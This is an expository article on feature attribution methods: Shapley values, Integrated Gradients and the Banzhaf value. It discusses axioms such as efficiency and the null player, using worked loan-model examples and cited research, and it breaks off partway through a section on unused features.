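# Desirable properties of feature attribution methods: what they mean, for whom, and for which data

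## Feature attribution, the Shapley value and the standard properties

A feature attribution method explains a machine-learning model's prediction by giving each input, or feature, a number called its attribution. This number represents how much the feature contributed to the prediction. In a model that scores loan applications, the features might be the applicant's income, savings and postcode. Attribution is easy for a linear model, and practitioners routinely inspect the product of each feature's value and its coefficient. Deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees have no such coefficients, and researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods for them over the past decade. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) suggested that developers could use attributions to debug a network or extract rules from it, and that a doctor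 could use them to see which part of a scan had led to a diagnosis.

Attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the features. There is usually no true answer against which to check the explanations. One common test changes the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the model's score falls, but the score may fall only because the training data contained no images altered in this way. Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical test they could think of distinguished artefacts of the altered data from faults in the model or the attribution method. They therefore turned to axioms, which are properties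 that a method should have whatever the model and that can be proved or refuted mathematically.

A local attribution gives each feature a number for one prediction, while a global attribution gives each feature a single number for a whole model or dataset, such as its share of the model's accuracy. The two can differ sharply. For example, savings may matter a lot to a loan model overall but receive a local attribution of zero for an applicant whose savings equal those of the person the method compares her to.

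### Three choices behind an attribution

*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) breaks the construction of an attribution into three choices: a quantity to explain, a value function, and a rule that divides the quantity among the features.

The quantity is usually the model's output for one input, but analysts also divide the variance of a model's predictions or its average error. Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin (2021), in *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift*, divide the change in a model's predictions between two samples. This would help a lender whose quarterly loan budget runs out in a month because the applicants no longer resemble the training data.

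A small loan model makes the other two choices concrete. Its score is

$$f = 10I + 10S + 20IS,$$

where income $I$ and savings $S$ are yes/no features, equal to 1 if the applicant has enough of each and 0 if not. The model also receives a yes/no feature $P$ for the postcode and makes no use of it. The applicant has all three features equal to 1, so her score is 10 + 10 + 20 = 40. The last 20 points belong to neither income nor savings alone, since an applicant gets them only by having both.

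To find out what income contributes, we need the score without it, but the model can't compute that because it needs a value for every feature. We therefore have to choose a value function $v$. For any set of features $T$, $v(T)$ is the output we assume when we know only the features in $T$. (Most papers write $S$ for the set, but here $S$ is savings.) When $T$ contains every feature, $v(T)$ is the model's actual output. For smaller sets, there are three common rules for choosing $v(T)$.

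The simplest rule fills in the absent features from a baseline, a fixed input $x'$ with which the method compares the explained input $x$:

$$v(T) = f(x_T,\, x'_{\text{rest}}).$$

For images the usual baseline is a black picture. For the loan model it could be an applicant with all three features at 0.

An interventional value function uses many baselines at once. It takes people at random from the data, overwrites their features in $T$ with the applicant's own values, leaves the rest alone, and averages the resulting scores:

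$$v(T) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_T,\, X_{\text{rest}})\big].$$

The absent features thus come from the data without regard to the values of the present ones. A conditional value function, also called observational, averages only over people who already share the applicant's values on $T$:

$$v(T) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_T = x_T\big].$$

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) prove that the interventional and conditional rules coincide when the features are statistically independent. Real features are usually dependent, so an interventional rule may evaluate the model on people who could not exist, such as a pregnant man, while a conditional rule can credit a feature for the effects of other features that it predicts.

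Even "drawn from the data" is ambiguous. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that multiplies two yes/no features which are always equal, each being 1 half the time. The average output is 0.5 if both values are drawn from the same person but 0.25 if each is drawn from a different person, so the attributions must add up to a different total. Shanbhag and colleagues stress that a baseline is present in all these cases, even where the formula doesn't show it. A value function that averages over data compares the input with a population rather than with one other input.

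### The Shapley value

With three features a value function yields eight numbers, one for each set, and with $n$ features it yields $2^n$. The third choice is a rule that condenses them into one number per feature. The best-known rule is the Shapley value. Put the features in some order, add them one at a time, and record by how much $v$ changes when feature $i$ arrives. This change is the feature's marginal contribution. The Shapley value is the average of the marginal contributions over all possible orders:

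$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features and $|T|$ the number of features in $T$. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the features in $T$ come before $i$.

For the loan model, suppose that income and savings are independent, that each is present with probability 1/2, and that $P$ always equals $I$, as if everyone with a good income lived in the same district. A quarter of people then have neither income nor savings and score 0, half have exactly one and score 10, and a quarter have both and score 40. The mean score is (0 + 10 + 10 + 40)/4 = 15. If we know only that the applicant has income, the interventional value is the average of 10 (no savings) and 40 (savings), which is 25. It is also 25 if we know only that she has savings.

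| Known features | $v$ with the all-zero baseline | Interventional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 15 |
| income | 10 | 25 |
| savings | 10 | 25 |
| income and savings | 40 | 40 |

The model ignores the postcode, so adding it to any row changes neither column. Its marginal contributions are all zero, and so is its Shapley value. The contributions of income and savings depend only on which of the two comes first, and each comes before the other in half of the orders.

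- **All-zero baseline.** Income adds 10 − 0 = 10 when it comes before savings and 40 − 10 = 30 when it comes after, so its Shapley value is (10 + 30)/2 = 20. Savings gets 20 in the same way. The values 20, 20 and 0 sum to 40.
- **Interventional.** Income adds 25 − 15 = 10 when it comes first and 40 − 25 = 15 when it comes second, so its value is (10 + 15)/2 = 12.5. Savings gets 12.5 too. The values 12.5, 12.5 and 0 sum to 25, the distance between the applicant's 40 and the mean of 15.

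The factorial formula gives the same result. With the all-zero baseline, the sets that can precede income are the empty set, savings, the postcode, and both together, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The weighted sum is 10/3 + 30/6 + 10/6 + 30/3 = 20.

Both 20 and 12.5 are valid. The first compares the applicant with somebody who has neither income nor savings, and the second compares her with the applicants at large. The second is also an average over individual baselines. Compared with a person who has neither income nor savings, the applicant's income gets 20. If the other person has income but no savings, it gets 0, since the two do not differ in income, and savings gets all 30 points of the difference. If the other person has savings but no income, income gets 30, and if the two are identical it gets 0. The average of 20, 0, 30 and 0 is 12.5. Being able to choose an individual baseline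 can be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that an explanation for a refused applicant could use a baseline that matches her on everything she cannot change, so that only features she can change receive any attribution. However, somebody has to choose the baseline, and the reader has to keep it in mind.

The conditional value function gives the postcode a non-zero attribution in this population, because the postcode reveals income.

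Averaging over orders is also a choice. If income always came first, income would get 10 and savings 30 with the all-zero baseline, and the attributions would still sum to 40. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that any probability distribution over the orders produces attributions with the right total, and that the Shapley value is the case in which all orders are equally likely. In the loan model, this splits the joint bonus of 20 points evenly between income and savings, which is a reasonable convention but does not follow from the formula for $f$.

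Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, the most familiar use of this rule. SHAP takes the Shapley values of the model's expected output given the known features, which is a conditional value function. To make the computation manageable, however, Lundberg and Lee offer approximations that treat the features as independent, and these use an interventional value function. Readers therefore can't tell from theSHAP label alone which value function produced the numbers.

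### Integrated Gradients and other methods

Computing exact Shapley values for $n$ features requires $2^n$ evaluations of the value function. Sarpong and Commey consider this infeasible beyond about 20 features, but an image has thousands of pixels. For neural networks, it takes less computation to use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly.

The gradient at the input alone can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based attribution is zero as well, although moving $x$ from a baseline of 0 to 2 produced the entire output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

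$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the flat example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole change in the output. In the loan model with the all-zero baseline, all features equal $\alpha$ at each point of the line. The gradient for income is $10 + 20\alpha$, and its integral is 10 + 10 = 20. Integrated Gradients gives 20, 20 and 0, the same as the Shapley value, although it uses gradients at intermediate inputs, such as an applicant whose income feature is 0.5.

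Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value do not agree on all models. One example is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of zero for both and an input of $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated Gradients credits the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature one half, because the output stays at zero until both features have changed from their baseline values to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either result seems "somewhat subjective". They favor Integrated Gradients on practical grounds, because it needs only 20 to 300 calls to the network and avoids inputs that combine parts of the image with parts of the baseline.

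Two other methods recur in the literature. LIME evaluates the model on altered copies of the input, fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses its coefficients as attributions. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes a neural network's output back through the layers to the inputs, keeping the total the same at each layer.

### From dividing costs to explaining predictions

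Researchers judge feature attribution methods by properties that are older than the methods. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a measure of what taking part in a cooperative game is worth to each player. Such a game specifies what each group of players, or coalition, could secure by acting together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described his measure as an unbiased measure of a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. He had derived it from three axioms, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. The efficiency axiom required that whenever a group accounts for everything the game can yield, its members' shares sum to the group's worth. Adding a useless player to such a group leaves its worth unchanged, so that player's share must be zero.

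Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, extended the idea to games with a continuum of players, each of them negligible. Economists then applied both versions to cost sharing, where participants demand different amounts of something and the total cost depends on all the demands together. Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, examined methods that are additive in the cost function and charge nothing to anyone whose demand does not affect the cost. They considered four further axioms, including one on the units of measurement and one on what happens when a participant demands more. Each axiom seems reasonable alone, but no method in that class satisfies all four. Integrated Gradients is the Aumann–Shapley pricing method from this literature, with an arbitrary baseline in place of zero demand.

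Machine learning adopted the Shapley value and its axioms gradually. In the early 2010s, Štrumbelj and Kononenko used the Shapley value to divide single predictions among features, and Datta, Sen and Zick did similar work on algorithmic transparency in 2016. The two papers of 2017 made the axioms the standard argument for a method. Lundberg and Lee listed three "desirable properties": local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Sundararajan and colleagues started from sensitivity and implementation invariance, and added completeness, linearity and symmetry. In 2020, Sundararajan and Najmi added further properties from the cost-sharing literature.

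### The standard properties

| Property | Other names | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | completeness, local accuracy, conservation | The attributions sum to the output minus the baseline output. |
| Null player | dummy | A feature that never changes the value function, whatever other features are present, receives zero. |
| Zero for unused features | dummy, sensitivity (b) | A feature on which the model, as a mathematical function, does not depend receives zero. |
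| Sensitivity (a) | | If input and baseline differ in one feature only and the outputs differ, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. |
| Missingness | | A feature missing from the explained input receives zero. |
| Symmetry | | Two features that are interchangeable in the value function receive equal attributions. |
| Linearity | additivity | The attributions of a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their attributions. |
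| Consistency | monotonicity, strong monotonicity | If a feature's marginal contributions are at least as large in one model as in another, its attribution is too. |
| Implementation invariance | | Two models that compute the same function receive the same attributions. |
| Affine scale invariance | | A change in a feature's units or zero point, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the attributions unchanged. |
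| Demand monotonicity | | If the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its attribution. |
| Proportionality | | If the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, attributions are proportional to feature values. |
| Continuity | | A small enough change in the input changes the attributions only slightly. |

The same name can refer to different properties in different papers. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives "additivity" as the game-theoretic term for local accuracy, whereas Friedman and Moulin use it for additivity in the cost function, which belongs under linearity. Missingness in Lundberg and Lee concerns features marked as absent, but Sarpong and Commey's wording covers any feature whose value equals the baseline's. "Dummy" is the most confusing name, since some authors use it for a null player and others for an unused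 feature. Shapley dealt with only one function, the worth of each coalition, but an attribution method has two, the model and the value function built from it. A feature that the model does not use can still affect the value function.

The move from economics to machine learning also changed who has a stake in the result. In the cost-sharing problem, the players pay. A farmer has a grievance if she must help pay for a canal that never reaches her land, or if she pays more than a neighbour with identical demands. The axioms express what such people could reasonably insist on. Sundararajan and Najmi translate the problem term by term: the cost function becomes the model, the players become features, and the cost shares become attributions. But features such as income and savings receive no payment and can have no grievance. The person with a stake in the attributions is their reader, who needs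 to avoid drawing false conclusions from them. Sundararajan and Najmi call symmetry "a natural requirement with obvious justification", but it seems obvious partly because it is fair to people who share a cost.

Il Idrissi and colleagues go further, arguing that the Shapley value's axioms govern only how to divide the value function and cannot fix a badly chosen value function, so efficiency is the only axiom that matters for explaining a model. This is right about properties stated for the value function, such as the null-player property and symmetry in the table, but it does not apply to properties stated for the model itself. For example, requiring that unused features receive zero rules out the conditional value function for the loan model, because it gives a share of the score to the postcode, which the model does not use.

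## Efficiency: attributions that sum to the prediction

An attribution method satisfies efficiency if the attributions for a prediction add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output:

$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset).$$

In the loan model, the applicant's attributions sum to 40 − 0 = 40 with the all-zero baseline and to 40 − 15 = 25 with the interventional value function.

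The property has four names because it comes from four settings. Economists call the division of a payoff "efficient" when nothing is left over. The word does not refer here to computing speed, or to the precision of a statistical estimate, which is its meaning in the title of *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026). Sundararajan and colleagues call the property "completeness" because the attributions account for the whole change in output. Lundberg and Lee call it "local accuracy". They treat the explanation as a small linear model with $v(\emptyset)$ as its intercept and one term per feature. Efficiency then means that the linear model reproduces the prediction for the explained input, though perhaps for no other. The name "conservation" comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, where the conserved total is the output itself, so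 it matches the definition above only when the baseline output is zero.

### Why the sum comes out right

For the Shapley value, take one order of the features, say income, postcode, savings. The three marginal contributions add up to

$$[v(I) - v(\emptyset)] + [v(I,P) - v(I)] + [v(I,P,S) - v(I,P)].$$

Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes to $v(I,P,S) - v(\emptyset)$. With the interventional values, the sum is 10 + 0 + 15 = 25. The total is the same in every order, so averaging over orders doesn't change it. The proof holds for any model and value function, so even a badly chosen value function produces attributions that sum to the correct total.

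For Integrated Gradients, let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at a point on the straight line from baseline to input. By the chain rule, its slope is a sum with one term per feature:

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating each term from 0 to 1 gives that feature's attribution. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the whole slope gives $g(1) - g(0)$, which is the output minus the baseline output. In the loan model the slope is $(10 + 20\alpha) + (10 + 20\alpha) + 0$, which integrates to 20 + 20 + 0 = 40.

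For this second proof, Sundararajan and colleagues require the model to be a continuous function whose partial derivatives are discontinuous only on a negligible set of points. Networks built from the usual components meet this condition, but decision trees don't. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if $x$ is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. Integrated Gradients would therefore attribute nothing to $x$, although $x$ changed the output from 0 to 1.

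Software approximates the integral with a finite number of gradients, and the sum of the attributions can reveal the approximation error. If we evaluate the loan model's gradient only at $\alpha$ = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, income and savings get 22.5 each and the total is 45 instead of 40, so four steps are too few. This check can't detect errors in Shapley values estimated from a sample of orders, because the attributions from even a single order sum to the exact total, however far they are from their averages over all orders.

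### What a fixed total is good for

Efficiency is obviously needed in cost sharing. If a canal costs $40,000 and the farmers' shares come to $35,000, the builder is $5,000 short. Feature attributions don't have to cover a bill, so efficiency needs another justification in machine learning. The usual one is that the sum ties the attributions to a quantity the reader can look up. Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a sanity check that the accounting is reasonably comprehensive. They consider it clearly desirable when people use a model's numeric score and not just its top label, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit features. If a customer's premium is $300 above the baseline, attributions that add up to $240 leave $60 unexplained.

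The sum of the attributions has the same unit as the model's output. If an analyst explains a classifier's log-odds, the attributions are also in log-odds, not percentage points.

Il Idrissi and colleagues regard efficiency as the one axiom that matters because it ties the sum of the attributions to a stated quantity. If the value function equals that quantity when all features are present, any efficient rule will divide exactly that quantity. They argue that SHAP became popular mainly because it decomposes a prediction, and less because of how the Shapley value averages contributions.

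One of their examples shows that efficient rules can divide the same total differently. A model adds two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and ignores a third, $X_3$, which is correlated with $X_1$. The total is the variance of the model's predictions. If the correlation is 0.8, the Shapley value gives the three features 34%, 50% and 16% of that variance. Proportional marginal effects, another efficient rule, gives them 50%, 50% and 0%.

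The claim that efficiency is enough is too strong if taken literally. A method that credits all 40 points of the applicant's score to her postcode is efficient, and so is one that gives each feature a third of the total regardless of the model. Il Idrissi and colleagues don't encounter such methods because they consider only two families of rules, those that average marginal contributions over feature orders and those that divide each joint effect among the features involved in it. Both families give zero to a feature that never changes the value function, so their argument depends partly on the null-player property, although they credit efficiency alone.

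### Explaining a change in predictions

People who have to account for a change in a total need efficiency most. The lender whose applicants have changed since last quarter is one of them. Shanbhag and colleagues call such a change in predictions between two samples prediction drift, and give a small example with the model $f = xz + y + z$:

| Earlier sample $(x, y, z)$ | $f$ | Later sample $(x, y, z)$ | $f$ |
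|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (3, 1, 2) | 9 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 8 | (1, 2, 3) | 8 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 15 | (2, 3, 1) | 6 |

Each feature takes the values 1, 2 and 3 in both samples, so a monitoring system that checks one feature at a time would detect no change. But the mean prediction falls from 8.67 to 7.67 because high values of $x$ no longer occur with high values of $z$.

To attribute the fall, we can treat the features as players and replace their earlier values with the later ones, row by row. Replacing $x$ first lowers the mean by 1, and replacing $z$ afterwards has no further effect. If we replace $z$ before $x$, the whole change comes from $z$ instead. Replacing $y$ never changes the mean. The Shapley values are therefore −0.5 for $x$, −0.5 for $z$ and 0 for $y$, which sum to −1.

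The split depends on how we pair the rows. If we sort the later sample by $x$, then $x$ does not change in any row, and $z$ gets the entire −1. Efficiency guarantees the total under every pairing but does not determine which pairing to use. Shanbhag and colleagues mention averaging over all pairings to avoid the choice, which here gives −0.5 and −0.5 again.

They also tried the method on a simulated data error. Their model was a formula that predicted salaries from location, education, type of engineer and two measures of experience, and they generated 2,000 records for each of three days. On the second day, a bug changed "Springfield" to "springfield". The model treated everyone as living in the other town, Centerville, which lowered the predicted salaries. The method measured a drift of $7,022.46 and traced it to location on the second day.

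A rival method trained a classifier to tell the periods apart and identified the features the classifier relied on. At first it also identified location. But when Shanbhag and colleagues let experience drift as well, it identified experience, although a year of experience adds only $100 to a salary. A feature can make two periods easy to distinguish and still have little effect on the predictions. The Shapley attributions avoid this mistake because they divide the change in the predictions themselves. They are also in dollars, so a manager can compare the amount attributed to location with the amount that is missing.

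### What the sum hides

An efficient method has to hand out every point of the total, including those that belong to no single feature. Game theorists call the part of a group's value that none of its smaller groups accounts for the group's Harsanyi dividend. In the loan model with the all-zero baseline, income and savings have dividends of 10 each, and the joint bonus of 20 is the dividend of the two together. The even split of that bonus follows a general rule. As Il Idrissi and colleagues explain, the Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of the group:

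$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \ni i} \frac{d(A)}{|A|},$$

where $d(A)$ is the dividend of the group $A$. Income gets 10 + 20/2 = 20.

In a second loan model, $f = 20I + 20S$, income and savings do not interact. The applicant again scores 40, with the same attributions of 20, 20 and 0. But if she lost her income, her score would fall by 30 points under the first model and by only 20 under the second. She can't tell from the attributions which model she is facing. Attributions that sum to her score of 40 can't equal the losses in the first model, because the losses for income and savings are 30 each and add up to 60.

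The same thing happens with models trained on real data. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, trained a small decision tree on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one married person with a capital gain of $6,021, they held age and education at the person's values and switched marital status and capital gain between the person's values and a baseline. The predicted probability was 0.15 with both at the baseline. Switching only marital status to the person's value raised it to 0.67, switching only capital gain left it at 0.15, and switching both raised it to 1.00. The Shapley rule splits this increase of 0.85 into 0.685 for marital status and 0.165 for capital gain. A reader could take the 0.165 to mean that capital gain has a modest effect on its own, but here it has no effect unless marital status is also at the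 person's value.

Patel and colleagues propose reporting interactions separately. For a pair of features, their measure is the effect of adding both minus the effects of adding each alone. Here that is 0.85 − 0.52 − 0 = 0.33 for this setting of age and education. The full measure averages over all settings of the other features. Reporting interactions makes the explanation longer, since ten features already have 45 pairs.

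Positive and negative contributions can also cancel. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to measures of this kind, describes a value function with three features. It equals 1 if only the first feature is present, or only the second and third, and 0 in all other cases. All three Shapley values are zero, and they sum to the right total, which is also zero. Removing the first feature when all three are present changes the output from 0 to 1, but a reader of the Shapley values would conclude that nothing in the model matters.

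### Methods without a fixed total

Someone who only wants to know which features matter most doesn't need attributions that sum to the prediction. Kwon and Zou (2022) point out in *WeightedSHAP* that multiplying every attribution by the same positive constant breaks efficiency but leaves the ranking unchanged. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* that researchers often regard efficiency as a redundant normalisation when only rankings matter.

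The best-known alternative is the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power. It averages a feature's marginal contributions with equal weight on every set of other features:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big].$$

The Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which features can be added, and therefore to every size of set. The Shapley and Banzhaf values agree when only two features are relevant, so income and savings also get 20 each from the Banzhaf value. The two values can differ when three or more features interact.

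Suppose a model outputs 1, approving an application, only if three conditions all hold. The baseline is an applicant who meets none of them. A condition changes the output only when the other two already hold. Each condition comes last in a third of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. Sarpong and Commey observe that symmetry and efficiency alone force this equal split. The Banzhaf value averages a condition's effect over the four possible sets of other conditions (none, either one, or both). The effect is nonzero only for the last set, so each condition gets 1/4, and the three values sum to 3/4.

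An even simpler measure, leave-one-out, removes one feature from the full set and records the change. The table compares all three measures and also includes a model that approves if at least one of the conditions holds.

| Method | All three conditions required | Any one condition suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3 each, sum 1 | 1/3 each, sum 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 each, sum 3/4 | 1/4 each, sum 3/4 |
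| Leave-one-out | 1 each, sum 3 | 0 each, sum 0 |

Leave-one-out's attributions have sums furthest from the predictions, but it is the only one of the three methods that distinguishes the two models. An applicant who wants to know whether she would still be approved if she failed one condition can find the answer in the last row. However, leave-one-out gives zero to every condition in the second model, even though together they produced the approval.

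**Merging features.** Patel and colleagues derive a Banzhaf measure for groups of features from four axioms, none of which requires the attributions to sum to the prediction. Two of the axioms, symmetry and a form of monotonicity, are familiar. A third, the "limit condition", sets the score of the full set of features to its own joint effect, the Harsanyi dividend. The fourth, generalized 2-efficiency, requires that when two features are merged into one, the merged feature gets the sum of their scores. In their example, whether a program reads "isn't" as one word or as "is" and "n't" should not change the total influence of the text.

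The three-condition model shows why this axiom conflicts with efficiency. Merging the first two conditions leaves two players, both of which are required. The merged player's Banzhaf value is 1/2, which equals the sum of the two separate values, 1/4 + 1/4. Its Shapley value is also 1/2, but the two separate Shapley values sum to 2/3. Every efficient and symmetric method has this problem, because these two properties fix each player's value at 1/3 before the merger and 1/2 after it.

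Patel and colleagues found the same kind of discrepancy in the census data, which record education in two columns, one in words and one as a number. For one person, the Shapley interactions of these columns with marital status were −0.044 and 0.17, which sum to 0.126. Merging the columns gave an interaction of 0.23. With the Banzhaf measure, the sum and the merged interaction are equal by construction. This is an advantage when the division into features is arbitrary, as it often is in text.

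A ranking of features doesn't need efficiency, because rescaling the attributions leaves the ranking unchanged. Kwon and Zou also argue that efficiency can make the ranking worse. To compute a feature's Shapley value, one can average its marginal contributions separately for each number of features already present, then average the results with equal weights. Efficiency forces the weights to be equal, which wastes information if the contributions are more informative for some numbers of features than for others. WeightedSHAP drops efficiency and chooses the weights that do best on a measure supplied by the user.

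To test a ranking, Kwon and Zou reveal the features one at a time, starting with the largest attribution in absolute size. After each step they record the gap between the actual prediction and the expected prediction given the revealed features. The sum of the gaps is small if the ranking puts the most informative features first. They simulated a linear model with 100 features in which every pair had a correlation of 0.6. The average sum over 100 test inputs was 1.65 for the Shapley value, 1.49 for leave-one-out and 0.77 for WeightedSHAP. Leave-one-out ranked the features better than the Shapley value but was harder to estimate accurately, so WeightedSHAP combines a feature's contributions to feature sets of several sizes.

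They then compared rankings on eight real datasets, four with numerical outcomes and four with yes/no outcomes, using gradient-boosted trees as the models. They repeated each experiment 50 times, and WeightedSHAP chose among 13 sets of weights. Its gaps were smaller than the Shapley value's on all eight datasets. This is weak evidence, because WeightedSHAP chose its weights to minimise the sum of these gaps and the Shapley weights were among the 13 options, so it could not have done worse on that sum.

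The results on model accuracy are more informative because the weights were not tuned for it directly. On a dataset about aircraft wings, the ten features that WeightedSHAP ranked highest gave a mean squared error of 0.53. On a fraud dataset, its top 14 features gave an AUC of 0.995 (1 means that the model ranks every fraudulent case above every honest one). The Shapley ranking matched neither result with any number of features. Kwon and Zou acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of a good attribution and that other users may want to optimise something else.

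The gain may also be small in practice. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes that for tree models the Banzhaf value often ranks features much as the Shapley value does, and that it has computational advantages. An analyst who only wants a ranking from such a model therefore has a reason to use the Banzhaf value, but this doesn't give her grounds to distrust a Shapley ranking she already has.

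Naudot and colleagues advise users to start from the question they want to answer, and decline to name a best method. Leave-one-out may suit decisions about individual features, because it alone guarantees that the sign of an attribution matches the effect of removing the feature from the full set. The Shapley and Banzhaf values give a broader view of how features contribute in different combinations. If two methods rank different features first, Naudot and colleagues recommend finding out what each method measures before relying on either ranking.

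### Does an attribution without a fixed sum have a unit?

A defender of efficiency can object that attributions without a fixed sum have no unit. If three conditions each get 1/4, it is unclear what this is a quarter of. The objection is valid against arbitrary rescaling. Shapley values multiplied by seven still rank the features correctly, but nobody could say what a value of 140 for income means.

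This argument fails against the Banzhaf value and WeightedSHAP, because both average marginal contributions with weights that sum to one, which fixes the scale. Li and colleagues state as an axiom that a player who adds a constant $c$ to every group must receive $c$. A feature that always adds 10 points to the loan score therefore gets 10 under either method. In the three-condition model, 1/4 means that meeting the condition raises the output by 0.25 on average over the four combinations of the other two. The number has a unit, but it is an average effect, and average effects need not add up to any particular total. They would not be enough for the insurance customer, who needs shares of her premium.

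Rescaling the Banzhaf values can give them the right sum, and in the three-condition model it turns 1/4 into 1/3. However, the scaling factor differs from one model to the next, so the attributions for a sum of models no longer equal the sum of the models' attributions. Rescaling can also set every attribution to zero. In another example from Naudot and colleagues, the Banzhaf values are −1/4, 1/4 and 1/4, but the output is the same with all features present as with none. The attributions must therefore sum to zero, and the only scaling factor that achieves this is zero.

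## Features the model does not use and features that are absent

The loan model does not use the applicant's postcode, but the conditional value function still gives the postcode a share of the score. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Their dispute is hard to follow because several different properties about zero attributions share the same names.

### Null players, unused features, missingness and sensitivity

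A null player never changes the value function:

$$v(T \cup \{i\}) = v(T) \quad \text{for every } T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}.$$

An unused feature never changes the model's output:

$$f(x_i,\, x_{\text{rest}}) = f(x'_i,\, x_{\text{rest}}) \quad \text{for all } x_i,\ x'_i \text{ and } x_{\text{rest}}.$$

The model alone determines whether a feature is unused, but whether a feature is a null player also depends on the value function, and therefore sometimes on the data. With a single baseline or an interventional value function, every unused feature is a null player, because these rules only replace feature values, and replacing the value of an unused feature does not change the model's output. But a null player is not always unused. If the applicant's savings equal the baseline's, savings are a null player for her even though the model uses them.

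Lundberg and Lee's version of missingness applies only to features marked as absent. A row in a table usually has no such features, so the property usually doesn't restrict its attributions. The broader version in Sarpong and Commey does restrict the attributions, because it covers any feature that equals its baseline value.

Sensitivity (b) requires unused features to get zero attribution. Under sensitivity (a), if the applicant differs from the baseline only in income and their scores differ, income must get a non-zero attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues and Sarpong and Commey both derive sensitivity (a) from efficiency, but the derivation also requires that features equal to their baseline values get zero. Without this condition, a method could credit the whole difference to the postcode, which would satisfy efficiency but give income nothing. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values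 for a single baseline both meet the condition.

Sarpong and Commey treat "dummy" and "null player" as one axiom, and *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) uses "missingness" for the null-player property. Readers therefore can't tell from these names alone whether a method that satisfies the axiom gives unused features zero attribution.

A zero can also come from contributions that cancel, so none of these properties lets a reader conclude from a zero that the model ignores the feature. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) gives the example $f = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.3. At $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -0.7$, the interventional Shapley value of $x_1$ is $1 - 0.7 - 0.3 = 0$, because the feature's own effect of 0.4 cancels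 with its half of the interaction, which is −0.4. *Null importance* (2026) stresses that what a zero means depends entirely on the value function.

### How an unused postcode gets credit

In the loan example, income and savings are independent, and the postcode always equals income. If we know only that the applicant's postcode is 1, the conditional value function averages over people with that postcode. All of them have a good income and half have savings, so the average score is (10 + 40)/2 = 25. The interventional value is still 15, because it leaves everyone's income as it was.

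| Known features | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 15 | 15 |
| postcode | 15 | 25 |
| income | 25 | 25 |
| savings | 25 | 25 |
| income and postcode | 25 | 25 |
| savings and postcode | 25 | 40 |
| income and savings | 40 | 40 |
| all three | 40 | 40 |

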